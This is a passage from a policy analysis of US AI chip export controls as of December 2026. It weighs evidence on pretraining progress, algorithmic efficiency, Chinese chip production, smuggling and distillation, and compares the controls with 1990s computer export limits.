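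By 5 December the research firm SemiAnalysis had counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers or suppliers had delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI. It also estimated that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts had reached China, which would be around a million H100s. Both figures are early estimates from one firm, and some of the delayed deals may go ahead once the data centres have licences. Existing data centres have until 17 February 2027 to get licences.

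## Does frontier AI still depend on scarce top-end chips?

A limit on chip speed can hold back a rival's AI only if the most capable models need chips that the rival cannot easily get. Critics of the controls argue in three separate ways that this condition is not met, and they often present evidence for one argument as if it supported the others.

| Claim | Does it hold in December 2026? |
|---|---|
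| More training compute (the arithmetic operations used to train a model) no longer buys much capability | Probably not. Models have improved faster since 2024, though developers publish too little to measure the return on compute alone |
| A given capability needs less compute each year | Yes. Estimates run from about twofold to sixfold a year |
| Widely sold or foreign hardware matches the controlled chips | Only in part. A gaming card can run good models and China makes fast chips, but neither replaces the supply of top-end chips |

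### Has AI progress reached a plateau?

Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026), a February think-tank commentary, uses the plateau argument to defend selling H200 chips to China. In 2022 American officials believed that models would keep improving as developers added data, parameters and compute. If this led quickly to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at every intellectual task, delaying China by a few years might have secured a permanent American lead. But by 2026, the commentary argues, scaling seemed "to have hit a wall". New models brought modest gains, rival models had become hard to tell apart, and future progress would come from useful applications. On this view, strict controls would shut American companies out of the world's largest chip market and protect very little.

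The best evidence on this came nine months later, when OpenAI published a record of its pretraining. In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous body of text. Reinforcement learning then rewards the model for solving problems and giving good answers. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that prediction is the source of most of a model's intelligence and that developers should track it with a common measure.

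The measure is pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity. Raschka (2026) explains the calculation in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. The model predicts each token in a text it has not seen, and the loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probabilities it gave to the correct tokens. A lower loss is better. A loss of 0.91 means that the model typically gave the correct token a probability of about 40 per cent, and a loss of 0.76 means about 47 per cent.

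OpenAI measured its models on a fixed sample of its own code. The table combines those figures, as given by overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) and 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), with capability scores from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic. The scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number.

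| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | – |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | – |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.732 | – |

The plateau argument had some basis when Brookings published it. OpenAI's pretraining hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, as thezvi (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. It then improved quickly. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the figures for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. The lines meet in February 2026, the month Brookings published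 its commentary.

The sevenfold figure is less certain than the change of direction. OpenAI published results for only 13 models, few of them from after February. The philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the measurement produced the shape of the curve, partly because newer models train on more code and OpenAI tested them on code. OpenAI also changed how its models divide text into tokens, which can alter the score. Anthropic's figures show a smaller change, though they use different text, so their levels can't be compared with OpenAI's. They fell from 0.313 in March 2023 to 0.250 in April 2026, and then about twice as fast to 0.225 for an unreleased model in November.

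One explanation is that OpenAI fixed its technical problems, applied the research it had accumulated, and then used computing capacity that had built up in the meantime. The pseudonymous forum user gw (2026) recalls in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up pretraining. In March 2026 it finished a model that its president, Greg Brockman, described as the result of two years of research. If this explanation is right, the flat years reflected one company's engineering trouble, and extra compute helped as soon as OpenAI could use it.

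Capability kept rising while the loss was flat. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o because OpenAI trained it with far more reinforcement learning. The research group Epoch AI found that the best score on its index grew almost twice as fast from April 2024 as in the two years before. The Brookings commentary was therefore wrong to conclude that AI progress had paused, since the pause affected only one stage of training at one leading company.

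In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tried to separate the two stages using 19 reasoning models whose weights anyone can download, released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with the same pretraining loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open models overall improved by 13.3 points a year, so about half of the progress (35 to 75 per cent, allowing for error) came from outside pretraining. The result hardly changed when Ivanov measured loss on web text instead of code, which weakens Ord's objection a little.

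None of this isolates the effect of compute. A lower loss can come from better data or methods as well as from a larger training run, and Raschka wished that OpenAI had published the number of training operations beside each result. Returns to compute have always diminished, because loss falls roughly as a power of compute. If the power is 0.05, for example, ten times as much compute removes about 11 per cent of the loss that training can still remove, and another tenfold increase removes about 11 per cent of what remains. Steady growth in compute should therefore bring slowly shrinking gains, so compute alone is unlikely to explain the acceleration of 2026.

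GPT-4.5 is the closest thing to a public test of larger pretraining runs. OpenAI made it larger than its predecessors and gave it little of the reinforcement learning that produced o1 and o3. It scored 10 points above GPT-4o, a real gain, though some of it may come from nine months of better methods. The smaller o1 scored higher still. For developers deciding how to spend their money in 2024 and 2025, a bigger pretraining run was often a worse choice than more reinforcement learning. This is far from showing that more compute had stopped improving models, especially since reinforcement learning also runs on AI chips.

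### How quickly does a given capability get cheaper?

The case that models need less compute each year is much stronger. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. Better training methods and data therefore let developers reach the same capability a year later with about a sixth of the operations.

Such a rate quickly changes the number of chips a project needs. Suppose a training run takes 10²⁶ operations and each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. That is about 40 per cent of the H100's theoretical 16-bit speed, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data.

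1. Ninety days contain about 7.8 million seconds, so one chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ × 7.8 × 10⁶, or about 3.1 × 10²¹ operations.
2. Dividing 10²⁶ by 3.1 × 10²¹ gives about 32,000 chips.
3. Two years of sixfold gains cut the operations by a factor of 36, to about 2.8 × 10²⁴, which takes about 900 chips.

Building a cluster of 32,000 H100s is a major industrial project, but a university consortium or a medium-sized company could assemble 900, and a smuggler could move that many in a few lorries. The combined TPP of 900 H100s is about 14 million, only slightly above the 12 million at which the American rule on overseas data centres begins to apply.

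The result depends heavily on the sixfold rate, and smaller experiments suggest a lower one. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on different combinations of the public methods and public data of each year from 2019 to 2025. With a budget of 10¹⁹ operations, better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12, and better model designs and training methods reduced it by a factor of 3.7. These improvements were mostly independent, so together they reduced it by a factor of about 44 over six years, or 1.9 a year.

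| Years after the first run | Chips needed for 90 days at sixfold gains a year | At 1.9-fold gains a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32,000 | 32,000 |
| 1 | 5,400 | 17,000 |
| 2 | 900 | 9,100 |
| 3 | 150 | 4,800 |

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Patel and Han left out reinforcement learning and any method that companies keep secret, so 1.9 is too low for the whole field. They also used runs ten million times smaller than 10²⁶ operations. As Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, many improvements help large runs more than small ones, and some don't help small runs. A developer with 900 chips might therefore gain less from the new methods than a developer with 32,000, and the sixfold column probably overstates what small clusters can do.

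Anthropic has since supplied evidence from large commercial models. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated capability growth in recent years. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that were the most capable available, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took considerably fewer. These totals include reinforcement learning. Kaplan's colleague Sam McCandlish added that outsiders had generally overestimated the company's training compute, and that progress could speed up without larger runs as AI takes over more of the research (IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026).

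"Most" allows exceptions, and these may be the strongest models, which matter most here. In a discussion on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Vladimir Nesov noted that the statement would still be true if Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, had used more. Nesov guessed that Fable 5 took about 3 × 10²⁶ operations and that methods discovered since would reduce this to about 10²⁶. On that guess, copying a model from June 2026 would still take about 32,000 H100s for three months.

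A run of 10²⁶ operations is already possible in China, though slow for most companies there. Several Chinese internet companies had each received about 10,000 H200s by late 2026. Using only those chips, one of these companies would need about 290 days to complete the run.

### Why the frontier does not get cheaper

The cost of reaching a fixed capability falls over time, but the frontier keeps moving because leading companies also use the better methods, and on more chips. Suppose a leading developer keeps its 32,000 chips for the two years in which efficiency improves 36-fold. Someone with about 900 chips can then reproduce its old model, while the leader can use the same methods to do a training run equivalent to 36 of the old ones.

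The advantage of having more chips can be expressed as time. If a rival has the same methods but only 1/k of the leader's compute, and efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, the rival trails by

lag in years = log k ÷ log g

as long as the leader's runs stay the same size. With sixfold gains, a rival with a tenth of the compute is 1.3 years behind. With 1.9-fold gains it is 3.6 years behind. Fast algorithmic progress therefore shortens the lead that a given number of chips can buy, but it doesn't remove the lead. If the leader's runs also grow, the rival has to buy more chips every year just to keep its share. And if the leader keeps its best methods secret, the rival falls further behind than the formula gives.

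Better methods also create uses for more compute. Patel and Han thought the main value of new model designs was that they made larger runs possible. When developers add parameters and chips, training can become unstable, memory can run out, and the links between chips can become too slow. Much research on model design has removed such obstacles, which makes a large cluster more valuable. An improvement that only saved operations would help a small cluster just as much.

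机器之心 reports Kaplan's view that a developer might stay at the frontier without using more than 10²⁶ operations in any one run, even if it put no limit on the speed of its research. Kaplan still called compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers also need it for experiments, reinforcement learning and producing artificial training data. A company could train its final model on 30,000 chips but need many times that number for the research that led to it.

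### Gaming cards and downloadable models

In August 2025 Epoch AI estimated that a single Nvidia RTX 5090, a top gaming card that cost under $2,500, could run models as good as the best of 6 to 12 months earlier. According to Longterm Wiki's summary, the lag was six or seven months on three of the four measures and twelve on LMArena, where people compare models' answers. Epoch AI warned that developers of small models often tune them for particular tests, so the lag in real use may be longer, which is consistent with the LMArena result.

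This estimate covers only running a finished model, so it doesn't show that gaming cards can replace data-centre chips. Someone else has already trained the model, usually on thousands of data-centre chips, and released its weights. By TPP alone, matching the 32,000 H100s in the example would take about 76,000 RTX 5090s, and more in practice because the links between the cards are slow. Clusters on office networks had the same weakness in the 1990s. The RTX 5090 is also a controlled chip, since it is above the American limit.

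Larger downloadable models, which often need a whole server, come closer to the frontier. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best of them had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 points on its index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The gap had widened slightly from an October 2025 estimate of around three months. In hacking and other cyber tasks, the best open model, the Chinese GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

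In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judged that the Chinese models GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the programming and agent tasks that had made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast. By contrast, they thought almost nobody had used DeepSeek's celebrated R1 model of January 2025 for valuable work.

A four-month gap between released models understates the distance to the frontier, because American companies have stronger models that they do not release. Anthropic's unreleased November model scored 186.3 on the company's own index, 6.9 points above Claude Fable 5.2, its best public model. Outsiders cannot download such a model, pay to use it or learn from its answers.

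### Can Chinese chips replace the controlled ones?

The strongest example of independence from American hardware is GLM-5, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu. According to Brookings, Zhipu built it entirely on Chinese chips from Huawei's Ascend series, and it matched American models in programming at a much lower price. GLM-5 shows that Chinese chips can support serious training, but it is weaker evidence of how many models of that size China could train at once, or how much faster Zhipu would have worked with Nvidia's chips.

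In September 2025 Huawei listed its Ascend 910C at about 800 trillion 16-bit operations a second. That gives it a TPP of 12,800, about four-fifths of the H100's and well over twice the American limit. By this measure, a foreign supplier already makes chips as fast as some that the United States refuses to sell, although the measure does not account for software, memory or reliability.

Quantity is the larger problem. Bloomberg reported in the same month that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of these chips in 2026. At four-fifths of an H100 each, they would equal roughly 480,000 H100s. Epoch AI estimated that the American company Broadcom shipped TPUs, the AI chips it makes with Google, equal to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Huawei may have made more or fewer chips than it planned, but even twice the planned number would equal only about half of what Broadcom shipped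 in that quarter.

Chinese buyers' behaviour also suggests that frontier AI still depends on scarce top-end chips. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the difference consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Companies would have little reason to pay smugglers if they could buy enough good Chinese chips, though some may have preferred Nvidia's because their software already ran on them. Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch AI has also found China more exposed than the United States to disruption of the chip supply chain.

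Brookings cited DeepSeek and Alibaba as evidence that the controls had limited effect, since both produced strong models while the rules were in force. But in those years H800 and H20 chips were sold to China legally, other chips were imported illegally, and Chinese companies rented computing abroad. The models therefore don't show what DeepSeek and Alibaba could have done with Chinese hardware alone. Their success means that the controls leaked or that Chinese engineers used their chips well, and probably both.

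### Distillation

A developer can also save compute through distillation, in which it sends many questions to someone else's stronger model and trains its own model on the answers. The stronger model's developer may have used a lot of compute on reinforcement learning to find good ways of solving those problems. The copier needs only enough compute to train its model to imitate the worked solutions.

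In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale". A Reuters report from November, *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, quotes one official as saying that Washington sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers told Reuters that it was one factor among several. Both sides have an interest in their version, and nobody has published a test that separates the effect of distillation from the effects of better engineering and more chips.

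Distillation can only partly replace compute. The copier needs a stronger model to learn from, so distillation can shorten its lag but not put it ahead. The copier also needs access to that model. If the leader keeps its best model private, or detects and blocks bulk questioning, the copier has to wait for the public version. The student model still needs a good base, and pretraining that base takes chips. Distillation therefore makes followers less dependent on scarce hardware, but someone still needs that hardware to train the stronger model.

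American companies can use the same technique on their own models to make small, cheap versions of large ones. This is one reason models that run on gaming cards keep improving, and it means those small models also depend on large training runs.

### Chips for running models

Demand for chips comes from running models as well as training them. Every answer takes computation, and agents, which work through long tasks on their own, produce far more text than a chat does. A country that has downloaded or distilled a good model still needs chips to run it for millions of people or to set thousands of agents to work on one problem.

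Running AI models is also getting more efficient. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* combines chip sales with tests of how quickly the chips serve AI agents. The world's capacity to serve agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of computing power could serve about 1.8 times as much as a year earlier. Stewart reports that the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen faster than that of any other transformative technology.

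In June 2026, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* reported that demand for tokens appeared to be rising much faster than the capacity to produce them. Companies were buying more computing power in response. Since 2024, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year, doubling roughly every nine months.

How much the scarcity of top-end chips matters depends on how AI is used. One person with a gaming card can run a model good enough for many tasks, and no plausible shortage of data-centre chips would prevent that. Running the strongest models across a whole economy, or using them to automate AI research, takes chips in quantities that only a few suppliers can provide.

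## What does the history imply for AI chip controls if that dependence ends?

James Lewis, a fellow at the think tank CEPA, uses the computer limits of the 1990s to argue against controls on AI chips. He says the MTOPS limits failed because buyers could combine chips too slow to need a licence, and because officials had to keep raising the limits to match foreign supply. American rules also encouraged China to build its own chip industry, which Lewis ranks third in the world. He expects AI chip controls to have the same result.

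The record supports Lewis's point about combining chips. By 1999 users had built clusters of about 70,000 MTOPS from parts on general sale, and the limit Clinton announced the following year was 28,000. Lewis is also right that officials raised the limits to keep up with the market, but it was mostly an American market. New servers and desktops from American companies forced most of the increases, and in 1998 GAO found that tier 3 countries had no ready foreign source of computers above 2,000 MTOPS. Controls on AI chips could therefore fail even if no foreign company ever matched Nvidia.

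Lewis's evidence that controls create competitors comes mainly from products other than computers. After the United States blocked satellite exports, European manufacturers replaced American components and advertised their satellites as free of American controls. Turkey built its own drones after the United States refused to sell it any. Refusals to sell computers mostly strengthened programmes that governments already wanted.

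In *Hard Then, Harder Now*, Lind and Mastanduno draw a different warning from CoCom, arguing that controls which start small tend to grow and that larger controls are harder to enforce. Military and civilian industry overlap, so officials can find a security reason to restrict almost anything. Presidents also use controls to punish unrelated behaviour, and politicians gain by calling their opponents weak. The allies lose more trade with each expansion. The Soviet bloc accounted for at most 10 per cent of CoCom members' trade, but China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Lind and Mastanduno conclude that such controls work best in the short term, before the target adapts.

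The computer limits of the 1990s don't fit the first half of this warning. They loosened almost continuously, because exporters lobbied for it and the United States had no superpower rival. Whether controls grow seems to depend on how threatened a government feels. There is better evidence that controls leak. Gregory Allen, the chip-control specialist, told an interviewer that companies never stop looking for loopholes, while the US government can manage "one update per year".

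### The supporters' reply

Supporters of chip controls point out that China wanted its own chip industry long before 2022. An Asia Society commentary that calls the controls a success dates the effort to 2014. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) makes the same argument, though Anthropic gains from the controls because it competes with Chinese AI companies. The best evidence is that when the United States relaxed the controls and offered China the H200 in 2026, the Chinese government restricted imports. Lewis sums up his advice in *H200*, another version of his article, as "capture the market", but the Chinese government can prevent that whatever the American rules are.

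The dates do not fully rebut Lewis's argument, because controls can still give an existing programme guaranteed customers, as the 2015 ban on Intel chips did. The Asia Society commentary accepts that the controls pushed Chinese companies towards inferior domestic chips, and counts this as a success. It reports that the Chinese manufacturer SMIC's costs for its most advanced chips are 40 to 50 per cent higher than those of TSMC, the leading Taiwanese manufacturer, and that SMIC gets about a third as many usable chips from each batch. That is a serious disadvantage now, but years of protected sales could help SMIC reduce it.

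In *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*, published in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, Tao (2026) reports analysts' view that tighter controls could partly limit China's access to advanced computing power. The article also gives another reason for the move to domestic chips: Chinese demand for affordable AI services could speed it up. In the American debate, supporters and critics of the controls often disagree more about timing than about facts. Supporters care most about the next few years, when they expect AI to change the balance of power, while critics care most about the next few decades.

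### How AI chips differ from 1990s computers

In the 1990s, people could get round the limit by combining slow machines. Everyone now trains large AI models by combining many chips, so a limit on each chip makes a large cluster more expensive but cannot prevent one. When IFP, an American think tank, warned about the H20, Chinese companies were waiting for more than 1.3 million of the chips, worth over $16 billion. Measured by TPP, those chips equal about 195,000 H100s, six times the number needed to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in 90 days.

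American officials have learned part of this lesson. Their density measure makes it expensive to replace one large chip with several small ones, and a separate rule covers slower chips bound for a Chinese supercomputer. But that rule depends on sellers knowing where the chips are going. IFP thought Tencent had probably broken it by installing H20s in a facility that trained a large model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that officials also need ways to check on buyers after a sale, detect diversion and stop buyers from combining slower chips, none of which the controls provide.

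The number of chips needed also helps the controls. A weapons laboratory in the 1990s could do useful work on one smuggled computer, so a single careless sale could defeat the policy. A frontier training run takes tens of thousands of chips, so a government can lose track of a few hundred without enabling a rival to carry one out. The actual leaks may be much larger. American prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion of servers to China, and SemiAnalysis estimates that the restricted chips there amount to about a million H100s.

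*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) recommends guarding AI chips like enriched uranium. William Reinsch, Clinton's export control chief, had argued that computers, unlike uranium, were not a chokepoint. The comparison suits AI chips better than it suited those computers, because a bomb and a frontier model both require a minimum quantity of something scarce. But the number of chips needed to train a given model shrinks every year, unlike the amount of uranium in a bomb.

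This also changes how a fixed limit becomes obsolete. In the 1990s ordinary computers sped up until they passed the limit, but gaming cards are improving much more slowly by the government's measure, TPP. The TPP of Nvidia's best gaming card rose 27 per cent, from 5,285 in October 2022 to about 6,700 in January 2025. The tier 3 limit for civilian buyers used to double about every 15 months. The gap between gaming cards and data-centre chips has also widened. The 2022 card had a slightly higher TPP than the two-year-old A100, but the 2025 card had less than half the TPP of the H100 from 2022.

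Better software is the greater danger to the 4,800 limit. If developers find ways to train or run a dangerous model on slower hardware, the limit loses its purpose even if no ordinary chip ever reaches it. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) contrasts this with the Cold War, when hardware almost entirely determined computing power. The contrast is less sharp than the paper suggests, since the Stanford researchers had already found that better algorithms reduced the computing power military programs needed. But the effect is much larger in AI, and raising the limit does nothing to offset it.

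In the 1990s, sales of personal computers and workstations paid for the development of new processors, which supercomputer makers then adopted. Today the restricted chip is itself the leading commercial product, and its sales pay for the next design. Controls therefore threaten more revenue than the old limits on a few hundred large machines did. ITIF's *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership* (2025) calls the loss of the whole Chinese market "a cure worse than the disease". The immediate cost is smaller while chips are scarce, because Nvidia can sell them elsewhere, but it would grow if supply caught up with demand.

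China's own production is the main uncertainty over foreign supply. In the 1990s, processors were on sale everywhere, so a country refused a supercomputer could buy them and assemble one, as India did. China cannot as easily buy the means to make advanced AI chips. FDD (2025), a Washington think tank that supports the controls, notes that the United States and its allies hold the key technologies in high-bandwidth memory and advanced lithography, which prints circuits onto silicon. The best lithography machines come only from the Dutch company ASML. Controls on such equipment had no close equivalent for the workstations of the 1990s. Even Lewis, in *The End of Export Controls*, would sell China chips but withhold the technology for making them.

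Equipment controls have gaps as well. The United States announced its restrictions before its allies did, and Chinese companies used the interval to stockpile older lithography machines. SMIC has since used such machines to make 5-nanometre chips, though with many defects. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026) estimates how much these gaps matter. The table shows the ratio of computing power the United States would have to that of Chinese companies in 2030.

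| American policy | Chinese chip production grows slowly | Chinese chip production grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| A deal that lets Chinese companies rent from American cloud providers | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement against smuggling and remote access, and no more H200 licences | 17 times | 5 times |

The United States would have the same lead in 2030 under strict enforcement if Chinese factories do well as it would under the lenient policy if they do badly. The case for strict controls therefore depends on keeping manufacturing equipment out of China, or on using the lead before 2030.

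Remote access has been one way round the controls. Alibaba and ByteDance trained their main models on restricted chips in South-East Asian data centres, according to a Financial Times report that Anthropic cites. But a company that rents out chips can cut off a customer, which it cannot do once it has sold them. One of Lewis's own examples supports renting. The United States found it better to sell satellite images as a service than to sell the satellites, because this gave it more control over access.

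### Applying the three-premise test to AI

The Stanford researchers asked whether important work needed fast computers, whether rivals could do that work, and whether governments could control the machines. China clearly can do the work, since it has strong AI companies whose products its armed forces already use. IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* reports that scholars have documented dozens of military tenders for tools built on DeepSeek's models. Governments can partly control the hardware, because officials can watch the makers of chips and equipment more easily than the resellers and data centres further along the supply chain.

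The remaining condition, that important work needs scarce hardware, may or may not hold. The test also needs a new unit, because MTOPS limits applied to a single computer, while AI training depends on the total computing power one developer can use. The lower bound becomes the largest cluster a rival can own or rent despite the controls, and the upper bound becomes the smallest cluster that would give the rival an important capability it lacks.

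Suppose first that new uses keep demanding more compute. A rival can assemble 10,000 H100s, and the newest important capability takes 320,000 to train, so officials can set a threshold between the two figures. A year later the rival may have 20,000 chips, while better methods have cut the requirement to about 170,000 if efficiency improves 1.9-fold a year, or 53,000 if it improves sixfold. Within a few years the gap closes and officials have to give up controlling that capability, but by then a newer one needs a larger cluster. The threshold stays useful as long as officials keep raising it. The Stanford researchers expected weather forecasting and sonar to follow this pattern.

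If dangerous capabilities ran on ordinary hardware, every important use would fall below the lower bound. This could happen if a few hundred chips were enough to train a dangerous model, or if someone released its weights and a gaming card could run it. An effective limit would have to cover products that shops sell by the million, which was the problem with the Power Mac G4. The first condition would fail, much as it did for first-generation nuclear weapons, whose design could be completed on a personal computer. The possible users would also include criminals and small groups as well as states, and export licensing was never designed to stop such groups.

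The table lists what an observer would expect to see in each case.

| Evidence | New uses keep needing more compute | Dangerous uses run on ordinary hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Where new dangerous capabilities first appear | Only at developers with the largest clusters | Also at universities and small companies |
| How long others take to match them | Longer for developers with fewer chips | About the same for everyone |
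| Smuggling and overseas renting | Buyers pay well above the normal price | The extra payment disappears |
| Effect of more chips on the harm one user can do | Large, because many agents work at once | Small, because one good model is enough |
| Licence applications | Mostly for large data centres | Increasingly for ordinary business computers and gaming cards |

As of December 2026, most of these signs point to the first case for frontier models. Chinese companies still pay to rent and smuggle chips, and Zhipu had to cap new sign-ups for its coding product at 20 per cent of their earlier level because its servers could not handle the demand.

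Other evidence points to the second case. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. The forum user backslashN called this bad news for proposed international agreements that rely on monitoring compute. One such proposal, Plan A, would publish better training methods on the assumption that inspectors could watch every cluster large enough to use them. That assumption becomes less safe as the necessary cluster gets smaller.

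The two cases can also hold at once, for different dangers. Military advantage is relative, so a state that wants the best model will keep needing more chips. But a model that can help someone attack a hospital's computers stays dangerous even as newer models surpass it. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners access to Mythos Preview, a model that could find software flaws and combine them into attacks on its own. The best downloadable model trails the frontier by six to seven months in cyber tasks. If that lag applies to Mythos Preview, anyone would be able to download a comparable model by the end of 2026. Export controls could then fail to keep this ability scarce but still affect which country has the best AI.

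### What is a delay worth?

A control that will eventually fail can still be useful if it holds for long enough. Suppose a capability takes R chips to train and a rival can get L. Each year better methods divide R by a factor g, and the rival's supply grows by a factor h. The rival can train the model after

delay in years = log(R ÷ L) ÷ log(g × h)

If the rival needs 320,000 chips, has 10,000 and doubles its supply every year, the delay is 2.6 years if efficiency improves 1.9-fold a year and 1.4 years if it improves sixfold. Stricter enforcement that halves the rival's supply once adds about six months at the slower rate of improvement and just over three months at the faster one. Rhodium Group expects strict enforcement to have about that effect in 2027, when it would raise the American lead in computing power from sixfold to twelvefold. The formula assumes that the rival learns new methods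 as they appear and cannot copy the finished model. If it can copy the model, the delay may be much shorter.

Maurice Mountain's Cold War estimate for electronics was longer, at two to five years, but a few months may matter more in AI than they did then. According to Rhodium Group, the debate depends on recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their own successors. A delay of a few months could determine the outcome if the first country to achieve this gains a decisive lead, but it would matter much less if the gains come gradually. In an article that Brookings discusses, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, and Tal Feldman similarly asked whether AI might plateau, and wanted stricter controls if it was instead heading for superintelligence.

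A delay is also more useful to a government that has a plan for it. Rhodium Group describes one plan, which Anthropic and others favour, in which the United States would slow its most dangerous AI development to make it safer. It could risk this only if controls slowed China as well. American companies could also use the time to win customers abroad, as the Asia Society commentary recommends. Neither plan helps if the government uses the time to defend the export limit instead.

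The delay caused by export controls is hard to measure afterwards. Marks (2023), in *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War*, says they played a critical role in the West's victory over the Soviet Union, but AFSA's *Cold War Insights for Evidence-Driven Tech Competition Today* finds little hard evidence from the period of what they achieved. To measure the effect of AI chip controls better, officials should record now which Chinese models they expect and when, both with and without the controls.

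### What could officials do once ordinary hardware catches up?

Officials could let the limit move automatically. An Asia Society paper more critical of the controls describes a sliding scale based on performance, and lists regular updates and a standing panel of technical advisers among possible reforms. The effect depends largely on what the limit follows. If it rises with gaming cards and ordinary servers, a rival gains only what it could buy anyway. If it stays at, say, half the speed of the best chip on sale, a rival stays proportionally behind, but its computing power still grows every year. That may be acceptable if the concern is relative military strength, but it gives little protection against anything that becomes dangerous at a fixed level of computing power.

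A yearly review would be slower than an automatic rule but would let officials consider new evidence. The Stanford researchers recommended one, but the Clinton administration then left the main limit unchanged for three and a half years. The Pentagon rejected automatic increases in 1999 because it wanted the chance to object. A review with a legal deadline would preserve that chance and stop officials from putting off the decision. It would also give lobbyists a chance to influence the limits every year, which is a real drawback given how companies influenced the decisions of 1993 and 2025. For AI, the reviewers would have to study how much compute dangerous uses need as well as how fast ordinary chips have become.

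OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki has proposed limits on the models themselves. Leading companies would each promise not to pass agreed levels, based partly on pretraining loss, until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan welcomed the idea but saw drawbacks in basing a limit on loss. Like MTOPS, pretraining loss misses part of what matters, because it leaves out the gains from reinforcement learning. The limits would also apply only to companies that agreed to them.

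Limiting total quantity suits AI training better than limiting each chip's performance, because developers can replace fast chips with a larger number of slow ones. The United States has begun to move this way with its cap on H200 sales and its 12-million-TPP limit on overseas data centres. The figures are harder to defend. The H200 cap rises with American sales and is not based on any dangerous use. IAPS's *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s* concludes that China's capabilities would still improve dramatically. A customer could in principle match the data-centre limit with about 1,800 of the best gaming cards bought from shops, though slow links between the cards would make them much less useful for training.

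Any limit on quantity also requires officials to know where the chips are. A speaker in ChinaTalk's *AI Diffusion Export Controls* compared checking data centres without a baseline to looking for a needle in a haystack. The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would require companies to verify the location of exported chips. This could work for large data centres, which are few and use a lot of power, but not for millions of gaming cards. Limits on quantity therefore lose their value if dangerous uses move to ordinary hardware.

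Governments could instead protect the weights of the best models and the knowledge of how to build them. The 2006 computer rules are a good precedent, because they controlled the know-how for building computers more tightly than the machines. Lewis counts the design of military jet-engine parts among the few successes of export control, because officials protected the know-how as well as the product. Weights are worth guarding even when chips are plentiful, because a thief who has them can skip the training. But a single theft cannot be undone, and no American rule can recall a model that a Chinese company has published. The United States removed its export control on weights in November 2026.

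Protecting weights would not prevent distillation. Anthropic says Chinese companies have opened thousands of fraudulent accounts for this purpose. American companies could check customers more carefully and share information about suspicious use, though this would place some burden on honest users. Chatham House recommends combining customer checks with controls on chips and cloud computing, because a rival would find it harder to evade all of them. It adds that the allies would have to act together, which CoCom's members often failed to do.

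Unlike export controls, investment at home needs no inspectors and can't be evaded. The Hoover Institution's *U.S. sensitive technology export controls toward China* argues that a country's innovation depends more on how it organises its own research and industry than on trade restrictions, and that American advantages there might do more than controls to preserve the lead. The Soviet record supports this. But a rival who is behind can still be dangerous. Lind and Mastanduno point out that Soviet technology trailed for decades and still threatened NATO.

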